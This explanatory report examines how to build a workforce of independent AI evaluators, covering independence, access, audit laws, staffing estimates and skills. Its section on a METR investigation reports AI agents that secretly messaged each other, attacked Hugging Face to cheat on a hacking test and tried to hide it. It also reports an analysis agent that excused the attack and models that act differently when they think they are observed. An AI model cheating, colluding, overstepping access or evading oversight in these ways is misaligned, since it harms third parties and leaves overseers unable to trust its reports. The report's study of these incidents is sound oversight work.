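# Building a workforce of independent AI evaluators: skills, shared methods, institutions and funding

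## What makes an AI evaluator independent

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, record what it does, and draw a conclusion about what it can do, how it fails or what harm it might cause. The companies that build AI systems constantly evaluate their own products. Independent evaluation is the same work done by people the company does not control. It matters mainly to those outside the company, such as customers deciding whether to buy, insurers pricing a policy and regulators enforcing a rule. Few people can do this work, and even fewer organisations can. Efforts to change that include university courses, professional certificates, shared test software and new sources of money. What these efforts should produce depends on what "independent" means.

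An evaluator could examine a pharmacy chain's planned website chatbot in four ways. In a capability test, the evaluator writes 300 questions of the kind customers ask, such as whether ibuprofen can be taken with blood-pressure tablets, gets two pharmacists to agree on the right answers, puts each question to the chatbot five times and reports how often it was right. In red-teaming, the evaluator poses as a series of awkward customers, some of them malicious, and tries to talk the chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose. In a review of safeguards, the evaluator examines the defences themselves, for instance whether the filter that should catch such requests still works when the customer writes in Turkish. Finally, if the chatbot's maker has claimed in a published risk report that the product refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, the evaluator can check how the company arrived at that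 figure, which version it tested and whether the evidence supports the claim.

The AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union list several further kinds of evaluation in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Agentic evaluations test systems that use tools and work through long tasks. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with, for example, an internet search. The guidance also advises evaluators to decide in advance why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. A score on 300 pharmacy questions measures only how well the AI answers those questions. An evaluator who concludes from it that customers are safe has to argue for that conclusion, and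 much of an evaluator's freedom lies in being able to draw it or refuse to.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People use the terms evaluation, verification and audit loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them for work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether one specific claim is true, as the pharmacy evaluator does with the 99 per cent. An audit draws on both. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and concludes whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. Other people can then rely on that conclusion without redoing the work.

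A test is therefore one part of an audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists test results alongside monitoring outputs, logs, data and development records as evidence for an auditor to weigh. An auditor of the pharmacy chatbot would start from a rule, for example that no more than one in 500 answers about drug interactions may be dangerous. The auditor would want the test scores, the complaints file, the name of whoever approves updates, and proof that customers get the version that was tested. Sometimes the company will not have shown enough for the auditor to decide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) urges legislators to accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could pass by withholding information.

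AI assurance is the work of measuring and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, and it includes testing, auditing and certification. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. In January 2026 the group judged the upper two levels not yet feasible and placed the best existing practice at the lowest, so even a good audit of a leading AI company relied heavily on the company's information.

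### First, second and third parties

Auditors also sort assessors by their relation to the company. A first-party assessment is one the company does itself. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said of this arrangement that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

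Definitions of second and third parties differ, even between two 2022 papers that share an author. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a second party as the customer, or someone the customer hires, who checks that a supplier has kept to its contract. It defines a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged to carry out the audit, which the audited company may be paying. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) counts contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for people with no contractual tie to the audit's target. A consultancy that a developer hires to test its model can therefore be a third party under the first paper's definition but is a second party under the other's. The papers also classify journalism differently. The newsroom ProPublica found that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black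 defendants more often than white ones, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats this investigation as a leading example of a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues value such work just as highly but note that it is not conventionally called an audit.

The label "independent" has commercial value, so people dispute its use. Two outside researchers, working as contractors for the recruitment-screening company pymetrics, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. pymetrics marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many members of the research community objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

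Yet a strict ban on contracts would exclude most of the outsiders who see confidential information because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically share it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. It makes more sense to define a third party as any assessor that is neither the developer nor a customer or partner with a stake in the result, and to treat independence as a separate question. A third party may still lack independence. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes from other fields, including organic food labels, company accounts and nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

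How much independence matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outside assessors can confirm a company's safety claims, bring their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. A biologist who fills a gap in the company's knowledge can work well under its direction, but an assessor who confirms its safety claims for people outside the company cannot.

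### What access lets an evaluator see

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read the outputs, much as a customer can. An evaluator with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) and the intermediate values it computes before answering, and can train it further. Grey-box access is in between and might include the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, data and the company's internal test results.

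The pharmacy chatbot shows what black-box testing can miss. If it declines to discuss overdoses, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it, and a user who gets round the filter could reach whatever the model knows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for evaluators who get only the released product. The product's guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities, and query limits may leave too few results for a sound statistical answer. Some black-box arrangements reduce the problem by giving evaluators a version without refusals. Discrimination is harder to catch from outside. A tester can swap "Mr" for "Ms" in a job application and compare the scores, but a model may also infer gender from a combination of other details. According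 to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), altering inputs works well for variables with definite values and poorly for abstract concepts like this.

Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access can also produce false alarms, since an evaluator without time or context cannot rerun a suspicious result. They count information and time as separate parts of access. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For an example of limited information in an older industry, Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits had missed several major violations. According to the study, this was partly because managers screened documents and interviews before the auditors got to them.

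Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access. An outsider can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture, a leaked method for defeating a filter helps criminals, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks, though they concede that some technical tools for sharing a model securely are still too cumbersome for large-scale use. EU rules that were in draft in April 2026 leaned towards openness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, described them as covering weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider's own employees have.

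Even full technical access would not show everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and ordinary users often observe behaviour that controlled testing may never bring out. But whoever sets an evaluator's access also limits which problems the evaluator can find, even without changing the final report.

### Three conditions of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent when they can use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the infrastructure, meaning computing power, access to models, test data, software and funding. For example, a university group that runs its tests on a cloud company's free credits has a reason to avoid displeasing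 that company, even when it is testing another company's model.

Adan and colleagues, who studied African evaluation projects and joint tests between governments, add two conditions to this freedom of judgement and publication. Evaluators need the operational ability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. Adan and colleagues hold that all three are necessary and that none can substitute for another.

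A tenured professor studies chatbots through a public API, which lets anyone pay to query a model from their own software. She has freedom and continuity because she covers the fees from her research budget, publishes whatever she finds without outside edits, and has a secure salary. But she lacks operational ability. She can test only the released product, reaches her query limit early in the week, and cannot repeat the experiment after the company retires the model.

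A testing contractor can be well equipped and still lack freedom. Suppose it has forty engineers, its own computing cluster, white-box access to models months before release and a five-year agreement with the developer. It can run almost any test and repeat it next year. But the agreement forbids it to publish anything without the developer's consent, so when its engineers find something alarming, the developer decides how much the public learns.

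Suppose a foundation grant funds a non-profit team that picks its own targets, publishes in full, and has enough computing power and a decent access agreement. The team's current work is not compromised, but it has no continuity. The grant ends in six months, and by the time the developer ships a major update in month eight, the people who knew how to run the tests have taken other jobs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly.

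The broad definition of independence is the better guide for anyone deciding what to build, because someone who cannot properly test a model has little to say about it, however free she is to speak. One could argue that only the contractor has a problem of independence and that the other two just lack resources. Brundage and colleagues use the word in roughly this narrower sense, for assessors without commercial or political entanglements. Adan and colleagues admit that the link they find between controlling infrastructure and being independent is partly built into their definition. It is still useful to keep the parts of the broad definition distinct, since funding for computers does not remove a secrecy clause.

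Freedom of judgement is the hardest of the three to check from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a minimum of full editorial control, disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties to the developer, and no payment that depends on the outcome. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, also asks for control over scope and methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that barring everyone who ever had a connection to an AI developer would probably be impractical and undesirable, so much depends on disclosure. Disclosure suits financial conflicts. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and how they sway AI evaluators needs further research. For example, an evaluator who expects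 AI to end in catastrophe may read an ambiguous result quite differently from one who thinks that fear is absurd.

Evaluating the same developer repeatedly can also make evaluators less independent. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. But new evaluators must learn each developer's systems from scratch, and the evidence on compulsory rotation in financial auditing is mixed. A sensible compromise is to keep the same organisation but rotate its staff, as US law requires accounting firms to do with the partner who leads an audit.

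### How the shortage came to notice

Researchers studying algorithmic auditing were concerned about who would do this work before ChatGPT was released. For their 2022 field scan, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to such audits. Of the 152 who answered a survey, 56 had taken part in an audit and only 11 described themselves as third-party auditors. "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point", Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told them. The same year, Raji and colleagues found that regulators also lacked capacity, pointed to a US bill that would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts, and called for auditors to be trained and accredited. By March 2024 the concern had reached the US government. Respondents to a request for public comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration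 (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, saw no adequate workforce for evaluating AI systems. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) backed more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, and noted Anthropic's remark that red-teaming talent was inside private AI labs. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that strict rules on independence may leave too few qualified people who satisfy them, while loose rules would allow more auditors but perhaps lead to worse audits.

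## How much evaluation is being asked for, and what one evaluation takes

Respondents told NTIA in 2023 that the workforce for evaluating AI was too small, before any US state required developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has since passed a law requiring this, six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a national requirement. Whether evaluators can meet this demand depends on their capacity, meaning how much sound evaluation they can finish in a given period.

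Besides people, evaluation capacity includes compute, which is processing power or, for anyone testing a company's model from outside, paid queries to it. Evaluators also need access to the model, its records and the staff who built it, and enough time before somebody has to act on the result. They need surge ability too, so that they can take on an urgent job without dropping another. A shortage of any one of these can waste the rest. Twenty engineers cannot test an unreleased model without access to it, and a biologist with full access but only two free days is limited to what can be found in that time.

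### Binding and voluntary duties

Illinois has the firmest rule. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires some AI companies to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have followed the law. The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to comply. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty for skipping the audit as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company subject to the audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general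 may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The law creates strong demand for audits but much weaker demand for tests. An Illinois auditor must establish whether the developer has published and follows a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and how good its internal controls are. Much of that work is reading documents and interviewing people, and the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Developers must describe their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators took part, but they could apparently comply by disclosing that none did.

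The Act requires the auditor to be competent, which includes having experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists, competing for them with the small testing organisations that employ them now. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the time left to build up this expertise at roughly a year and a half. The duty starts on the same day for every existing developer, so they may all look for auditors at once.

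Congress could require audits twice as often as Illinois does. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require a large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor with a federal licence, twice a year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so it might replace the Illinois audit instead of adding to it. In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It includes independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for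 advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can choose to sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip this if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A shortage of evaluators would therefore excuse companies from outside testing. The EU can also create urgent work. According to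 The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, in place since June 2026, can trigger the European Commission's powers to investigate by issuing an alert about a dangerous model.

The earliest deadline is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may accept the work before they know what standards they will audit against.

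Of these four arrangements, only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor, starting in 2028. Two of the companies it would cover, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported it. Trade associations have been more doubtful. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups opposed AB 1405, a California bill to register auditors. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked the resources for complex audits. They had an interest in making the field look unready, but supporters of auditing largely agree that it is small. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits at every frontier developer, list rapidly increasing the number of audit providers among the most urgent challenges.

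### What one investigation took

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published an unusually full account of the resources behind one investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through long tasks using tools) on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

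METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers seven questions agreed with OpenAI. Three investigators examined which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement left out several questions a regulator might most want answered, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

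Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and were at its offices that evening. An organisation whose three best people were busy with another audit could not have responded that quickly.

The work took six days on site instead of the planned two because the first batch of evidence was too narrow. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then significantly expanded and revised its report. If the inquiry had ended on the second day, limited access and time would have left the public with a less detailed and less accurate account.

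The investigators also depended on OpenAI's staff, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the data. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers conversations like these the most important form of access. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask is no better off than one with no documents.

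METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits, mostly to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the evidence. That is about $22,000 of computing for each of the 18 person-days on site (three people for six days). OpenAI supplied the credits free, which bears on METR's independence as well as its capacity. It also raised the speed limit on METR's queries from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). With an ordinary customer's account, the investigators might not have been able to finish the analysis in time, even if they had the money for it.

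They needed the computing because there was too much material for people to read. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared the length of the transcripts alone to 10,000 typical novels. If a novel takes eight hours to read, three people reading eight hours a day would need nearly fifteen working years to finish.

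METR answered most of its seven questions, at least provisionally. It found that the agents had collaborated extensively and that there had been attempts at concealment. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. But the investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident, and they could not collect evidence directly from OpenAI's systems. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They could not rule out that some agents had tampered with the records, or that the model used to read them had misled the investigators.

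Most evaluations will be smaller than this one. METR describes the scale and complexity of the incident as unprecedented, and a yearly check of whether a company follows its safety framework involves far less text. But evaluators who test agents on long tasks get the same kind of transcripts, so reading them will take up a growing part of routine work too.

### How many people the work needs

If ten frontier developers each undergo two audits a year, and each audit takes eight people six weeks, the audits require 960 person-weeks of work. That is about 21 full-time evaluators, each working 45 weeks a year. If each developer also has six model tests a year, and each test takes five people three weeks, the tests require 900 person-weeks, or another 20 evaluators. All of these inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

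Some of the assumed figures can be replaced with figures from actual rules and proposals. Illinois requires one audit a year, not the assumed two. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names only four developers that the federal audits would reach: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The White House Accord's auditing deadline applies to six developers. Every row of the table except the last keeps the assumed team sizes and durations.

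| Scenario | Person-weeks for audits | Person-weeks for tests | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, two audits and six tests each | 960 | 900 | 41 |
| Ten developers, one audit each as in Illinois, no tests | 480 | 0 | 11 |
| Four developers, two audits and six tests each | 384 | 360 | 17 |
| Six developers, one audit and six tests each | 288 | 540 | 18 |
| Ten developers, two audits each (twelve people for ten weeks), twelve tests each | 2,400 | 1,800 | 93 |

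Even the most demanding of these scenarios needs fewer than a hundred people, about as many as a medium-sized law office. The true figure would be higher because the table leaves out management and test design. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build. Changes in the models are making this harder. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and its head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this no longer shows in newer models' visible reasoning. Even if evaluators spend half their time developing methods, though, the first scenario needs only 83 people instead of 41.

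Evaluators are not interchangeable. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot examine work that none of them understands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory third-party tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. A five-person team covering all four would need a specialist in each, leaving one person for all other work.

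Sixty tests a year, each needing one biologist for three weeks, add up to 180 weeks of work, which four full-time biologists could do if the tests arrived in an orderly queue. If each test can start at any time, independently of the others, the number under way at once will vary around an average of about 3.5, following a Poisson distribution. More than four tests would then be running about 27 per cent of the time, too many for four biologists even if none of them ever took a holiday. Seven biologists would be enough about 97 per cent of the time, but they would spend much of the year with no test to work on and would still have to be paid.

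Real releases are unlikely to be spread so randomly. Competitors have reasons to respond quickly to one another's launches, and deadlines in laws and accords push audits into the same months. If all ten developers in the first scenario wanted their audit in the same six weeks, the audits would require 80 people at once, compared with a yearly average of 21. Short testing windows before a release, like the few days that outside testers got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also increase the number of people needed at once. Finishing a three-week test in one week takes fifteen people instead of five, if the work can be divided at all.

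Incidents make the ability to add evaluators at short notice even more valuable. METR's inquiry took four weeks from the agreement to publication. If ten developers each had one such incident a year, and each inquiry took three people four weeks, the work would fill fewer than three full-time jobs. But hiring three people would not meet the need, because two incidents might happen in the same week and neither could wait. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine periodic in-depth assessments with reviews after every major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring in between. This would keep audits more current but make auditors' workload less predictable.

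Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the expertise they need use subcontractors or form consortia. Three audit firms might, for example, jointly retain one biosecurity team. This works well unless the firms need the team at the same time, as when three developers release models in the same week. Conflicts of interest further limit the number of available specialists, because someone who has just left a developer, or owns its shares, may be unable to assess it. Under the Illinois law, auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

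### Ordinary businesses

Frontier developers are only a small part of the possible market. A pharmacy chain with a chatbot, a hospital using AI to sort patients and a bank using it to score loans may all need somebody to check their products. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) explains that the federal draft does not cover most of them because it concentrates on the developers of powerful models. Bills in California would apply much more widely. In July 2026 the legislature was still considering AB 1018, which would require independent audits of automated systems designed for consequential decisions about people. Two other bills would require yearly independent audits of companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship.

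Nobody knows how many products such rules would eventually cover, but even modest assumptions imply a much larger workforce. If 10,000 businesses each need one check a year, and each check takes two people one week, the work would take 20,000 person-weeks, or about 444 full-time staff. That is more than ten times the number in the first frontier scenario. Checking 100,000 businesses would require over 4,400.

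These evaluators would need different qualifications. Someone checking the pharmacy's chatbot has to know about drug interactions and the questions customers ask, but seldom needs secret access to an unreleased model or $400,000 of computing. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point when it objected to SB 813, a bill on standards for AI auditors. It argued that health care, finance, transport and education each require their own substantial expertise. Training several hundred people to run competent checks in their own industries is an ordinary education problem, but it would do little to relieve the shortage of people who can judge whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

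### How much of the work AI can do

All these figures assume that people do the evaluating, but AI already does a large share of the work of building AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human staff worked. Agents that can run experiments for a developer can presumably run many of an evaluator's experiments too, so on an optimistic view the shortage of evaluators will soon disappear.

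METR's inquiry supports part of that view. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often directing teams of other agents, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out short passages for the three investigators to read. METR concluded that without the agents, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

The same agents were poor at deciding what mattered. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators often found hard to follow and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An agent also failed to make clear that a step in the attack was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second agent review this, it replied that the first might have overstated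 the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". Albergotti points out that this board consisted of other agents plotting on the unauthorised message board. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was harsher, telling reporters that the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the researchers themselves warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. These criticisms are fair, but the realistic alternative was for three people to read a tiny fraction of the evidence.

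People can manage some of the risk by checking certain kinds of AI work through sampling. To check how complete its evidence was, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. It also reconstructed the approximate times of the agents' actions and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Checks like these work when each item has a right answer, but they work badly for judging which items matter, because a sample of 100 messages will probably miss a single exchange, among 70,000, that changes the meaning of the whole incident.

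The model doing the analysis may also deceive the evaluator deliberately. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was analysing, and METR could not rule out that it lied in some of its reports, although the investigators found no specific case. An evaluator could use a rival company's model instead, but then the developer would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. A model running on the evaluator's own machines would avoid that problem, but the evaluator would have to buy or rent the machines.

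One inquiry with one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI will speed up some parts of an evaluator's work much more than others. Running tests and reading their output can be split into small tasks, many of which can be checked. Deciding what to test, whether to believe a surprising result and how serious it is requires the kind of judgement at which the agents failed when METR used them. Suppose that running and reading take up 60 per cent of the labour in a model test and that AI makes them ten times faster. The test then needs 46 per cent of the original labour, and the first scenario needs about nine full-time testers instead of 20.

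That would be a large saving, but developers' agents also produce more for evaluators to examine. OpenAI's agents generated those 10,000 novels' worth of transcripts within days. If the amount of material grows as fast as AI's ability to read it, evaluators will save no labour, though they may examine far more than before. The saving also comes mostly from work that generalists can do. When five developers release models in the same three weeks, an organisation with four biologists can have agents run every test, but it still needs a fifth biologist to judge the results.

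## The skills evaluators need and the programmes that teach them

A biologist who can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon usually can't also build the software that runs the test or work out how many questions the test needs. An evaluator is competent if they can do a particular kind of evaluation well enough for others to rely on the result. Competence has at least six parts: experimental design and statistics, software engineering, knowledge of a field of risk such as biology or cybersecurity, knowledge of the language and place in which people will use the system, audit practice, and clear reporting.

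### One test, several specialists

Testing even an ordinary business product can require nearly all of these. The bank Standard Chartered built a tool that drafts emails for its relationship managers, the staff who look after individual clients. It combines a client's data and investment preferences with market outlooks. The accounting firm PwC tested the tool independently. According to PwC's *Building trust in AI* (2025), the testers looked for invented facts, missing content and breaches of the bank's internal rules, and checked how robust the tool was.

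Someone has to turn the rules into criteria before anyone can count breaches. Suppose one rule forbids bankers to promise returns. A compliance specialist can say whether "this fund has never had a losing year" amounts to a promise, but a programmer probably can't. PwC found it difficult to turn rules into criteria. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, describes how a technical specialist may struggle to turn a legal doctrine into a measurement, while a lawyer who understands the doctrine still has to explain it in terms the specialist can use.

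The statistics are also easy to get wrong. PwC used synthetic test data, had human experts review the drafts, and used a language model as a judge to mark many more of them. Suppose the tool writes 1,000 drafts and 20 contain an invented figure. A judge that catches 90 per cent of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will flag 18 bad drafts and 49 good ones. Reporting all 67 as faulty would overstate the problem more than threefold. An experienced experimenter would have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged drafts, then correct the estimate. Dan Howl of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, gave "a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability" as an example of what assurance work requires. He was speaking on a panel reported in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, published by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and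 Wales.

An engineer then has to feed in the client records, collect the drafts, run the judge and record which version of the tool produced each draft. An email drafter is fairly simple to test. If the tool were an agent that sent the emails and updated the client's file, the engineer would have to build a fake mail system and a fake client database for it to act on. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so people who learned to evaluate chatbots have a lot to relearn.

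If the bank wanted to write to Kenyan clients in Kiswahili, the testers would need a Kiswahili speaker, preferably one who knew how people in Kenya talk about money and how fraudsters there imitate banks. Adan and colleagues record that in a 2025 test of AI agents by several governments, Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Translation alone would not have produced those tasks. Local knowledge also matters where everyone speaks the same language. Groves and colleagues interviewed an auditor who said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand," and they suggest that a sociologist who knows how bias works in housing markets could define fairness tests for an AI system that allocates homes.

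Audit practice includes knowing when helping a client has gone too far. A tester who cleans the bank's data before the audit and then assesses its quality is judging their own work. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that people with experience in risk management tend to recognise that boundary. Reporting comes last and is easy to neglect. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators publish their expertise, experience and credentials, because readers otherwise can't tell whether they had the skills for the job. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds that a team that lacks some expertise should explain how the gap limits its conclusions. Testers without a Kiswahili speaker should therefore say that they have no view on the Kiswahili emails.

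Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise even in technical knowledge, law and risk management, the three areas they considered essential. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists, but a small firm may not be able to afford to hire enough people. If it brings in subcontractors instead, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report. The lead auditor does not need each specialist's expertise, but must be able to tell when specialists, such as a virologist and a statistician, misunderstand each other.

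### How scarce these people are

Much of the evidence of a shortage comes from employers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms, particularly smaller ones, were struggling to attract and keep employees with the right skills. The sector employed an estimated 12,500 people, but independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Employers' complaints of a shortage are weaker evidence than a count of unfilled posts, and employers who make them often hope that someone else will pay for training.

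Customers for AI assurance also face skills gaps. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, interviewed government representatives and suppliers and found that skills gaps were limiting the supply of assurance. The same gaps inside government were increasing demand for outside evaluators, because departments that can't test a system themselves have to hire someone else to do it. British police asked the National Physical Laboratory for independent tests of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

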